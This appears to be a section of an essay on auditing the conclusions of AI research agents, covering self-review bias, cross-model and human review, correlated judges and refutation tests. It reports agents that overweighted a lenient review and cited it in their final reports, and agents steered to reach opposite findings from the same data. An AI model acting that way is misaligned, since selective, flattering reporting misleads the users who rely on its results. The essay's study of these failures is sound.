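Auditing agents can help people too. In a one-hour exercise, four reviewers who had a paper and its code found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each, while four who also had the full record and an auditing agent found an average of 3.5. With only four people in each group, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The exercise also can't separate the benefit of the agent from that of the record.

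These tests show whether a report matches its record. The supplement report would pass because its p-values are correct. An auditor therefore also has to judge whether the results justify the conclusion, which is harder.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

A fresh copy of the agent's own model is the cheapest reviewer and probably the least independent. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images, then judge wrong answers without knowing which model had given them. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own as when another model had made a comparable one. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because 79% of the new answers matched the original error or were compatible with it.

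More specific questions worked better. Jin and colleagues had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This reduced how often the model accepted wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer. A user checking the supplement report should likewise ask "Do any patient identifiers appear in both A and B?" instead of "Is this analysis sound?"

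A different model may catch errors that the first one misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by a Claude model. One review by that model plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by that model. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may be the better reviewer. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the best single system caught 71 of 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. A longer list of criticisms can also contain more false alarms, which a count of errors caught doesn't measure.

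Agreement among many reviewers is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers can make the same errors. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges from seven families that was equivalent to only about two independent votes because the judges shared errors. By the formula for the effective number of tests, that implies a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' errors.

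Approval from one current model can be almost no evidence that a result is correct. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed correct and incorrect versions of the same programs. Lenient reviewers accepted 77–95% of the incorrect versions, and strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. No reviewer's acceptance rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for correct programs than for incorrect ones. The likelihood ratio of an approval was therefore at most about 1.2 for a lenient reviewer and 1.6 for a strict one. The incorrect programs were built on false assumptions, which may be harder to spot than statistical errors.

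Human reviewers also miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a trial in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors. It also cites an audit of 340 statistical claims in which an agent and a human agreed on 86%, and a third check of the disagreements found that both had made mistakes. It is therefore better to have an expert check the disagreements than to assume that either side is right.

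The user, not the agent, should collect reviews of the agent's work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents received one lenient review and several harsh ones. Both gave too much weight to the lenient review and cited it in their final reports. Unfavourable reviews need to stay in the record, just as failed tests do.

### Looking first for ways the claim can fail

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* argues that agents should try to refute a claim before they build a case for it. Researchers have always known they should do this, but each extra check took time away from publishing. An agent that can produce a supporting analysis with almost no effort can attempt a refutation just as easily, so there is little excuse for leaving it out. The paper proposes that every claim come with the best attempts to refute it, and that reviewers use their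 own agents to try to refute it as well.

The paper illustrates the danger with two agents that analysed the same American health survey. One had instructions to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had instructions to find no link. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first found that each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D was associated with a 0.045-point lower depression score (p = 0.0006), and the second found no significant association (p = 0.855).

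The two results conflict less than the paper suggests. On the same scale, the second agent's 95% interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent only failed to detect the link. The proposal's main weakness is the same problem, because an agent told to refute a claim can choose a weak test and present the failure to detect an effect as a refutation.

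Even a true claim will eventually fail a fair test if it faces enough of them. A true hypothesis has only a 33% chance of passing five independent tests with 80% power each. The refuting agent should therefore plan, log and weigh its tests by the same rules as the first agent, instead of treating any single failure as a refutation.

Well-designed attempts at refutation can expose false explanations that seem well supported. Chen and colleagues wanted to know why some agent-written RNA programs did better than their own. Four explanations were supported by correlations and had a plausible mechanism, but controls fixed in advance showed that all four were wrong.

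More analysis of old data can't fully check an agent's verdict. The paper treats any claim from an agent as a hypothesis until an experiment has tested it. That standard is reasonable for causal claims, such as the one about the supplement, but too strict for purely descriptive claims, which new observations can confirm.

Strict checking also loses real discoveries. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of which are true, and has the detection and false-positive rates that Liu measured for Opus without the 5% rule. The user then retests every hypothesis the agent called "supported" on independent held-out data at a 5% threshold.

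| | True hypotheses supported | False hypotheses supported | Share of support that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's verdict alone | 74 | 306 | About 1 in 5 |
| Plus a held-out test with 80% power | 59 | 15 | About 4 in 5 |
| Plus a held-out test with 55% power | 40 | 15 | About 3 in 4 |

The retest with 80% power removes 291 false positives and loses 15 real effects, which is worthwhile for most purposes. A retest can miss far more real effects, and Liu's own held-out test detected only 25–28% of the signals. A user who only wants ideas for the next experiment may prefer the longer list from before the retest. A hypothesis that fails a weak retest is "undetermined", so the user can return to it when better data are available.

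### A form for the verdict

Someone other than the agent should fill in the one-page form below from the log. If there is no log, the second row should say so. Logs will often be missing, since most of the systems that Ding and colleagues examined came without seeds or traces.

| Entry | What to write | The supplement report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact hypothesis, the population and the smallest effect that matters | "The supplement lowers blood pressure"; no dose, population or minimum effect given |
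| Tests run | Every test, including unreported ones, and which of them the user fixed in advance | Five reported; total unknown because there is no log; none fixed in advance |
| Failed tests | Each failure, its power, and any excuse with the result of checking it | None of the five reached 0.05; E pointed the other way (p = 0.85); the agent blamed the dose without looking it up |
| Shared data | Participants, sources, models or biases that the tests have in common | Not checked; A and B may share patients |
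| Pooled strength | The combined result with every test included, for a low and a high correlation | p = 0.075 if independent, 0.22 with a correlation of 0.6; likelihood ratio at most 2.8 if independent |
| Remaining doubt | Other explanations, the agent's measured error rates, and the test that would settle the question | Exercise could explain the favourable results; error rates not measured; a randomised trial would be the best next test |
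| Verdict | Supported, contradicted or undetermined | Undetermined |
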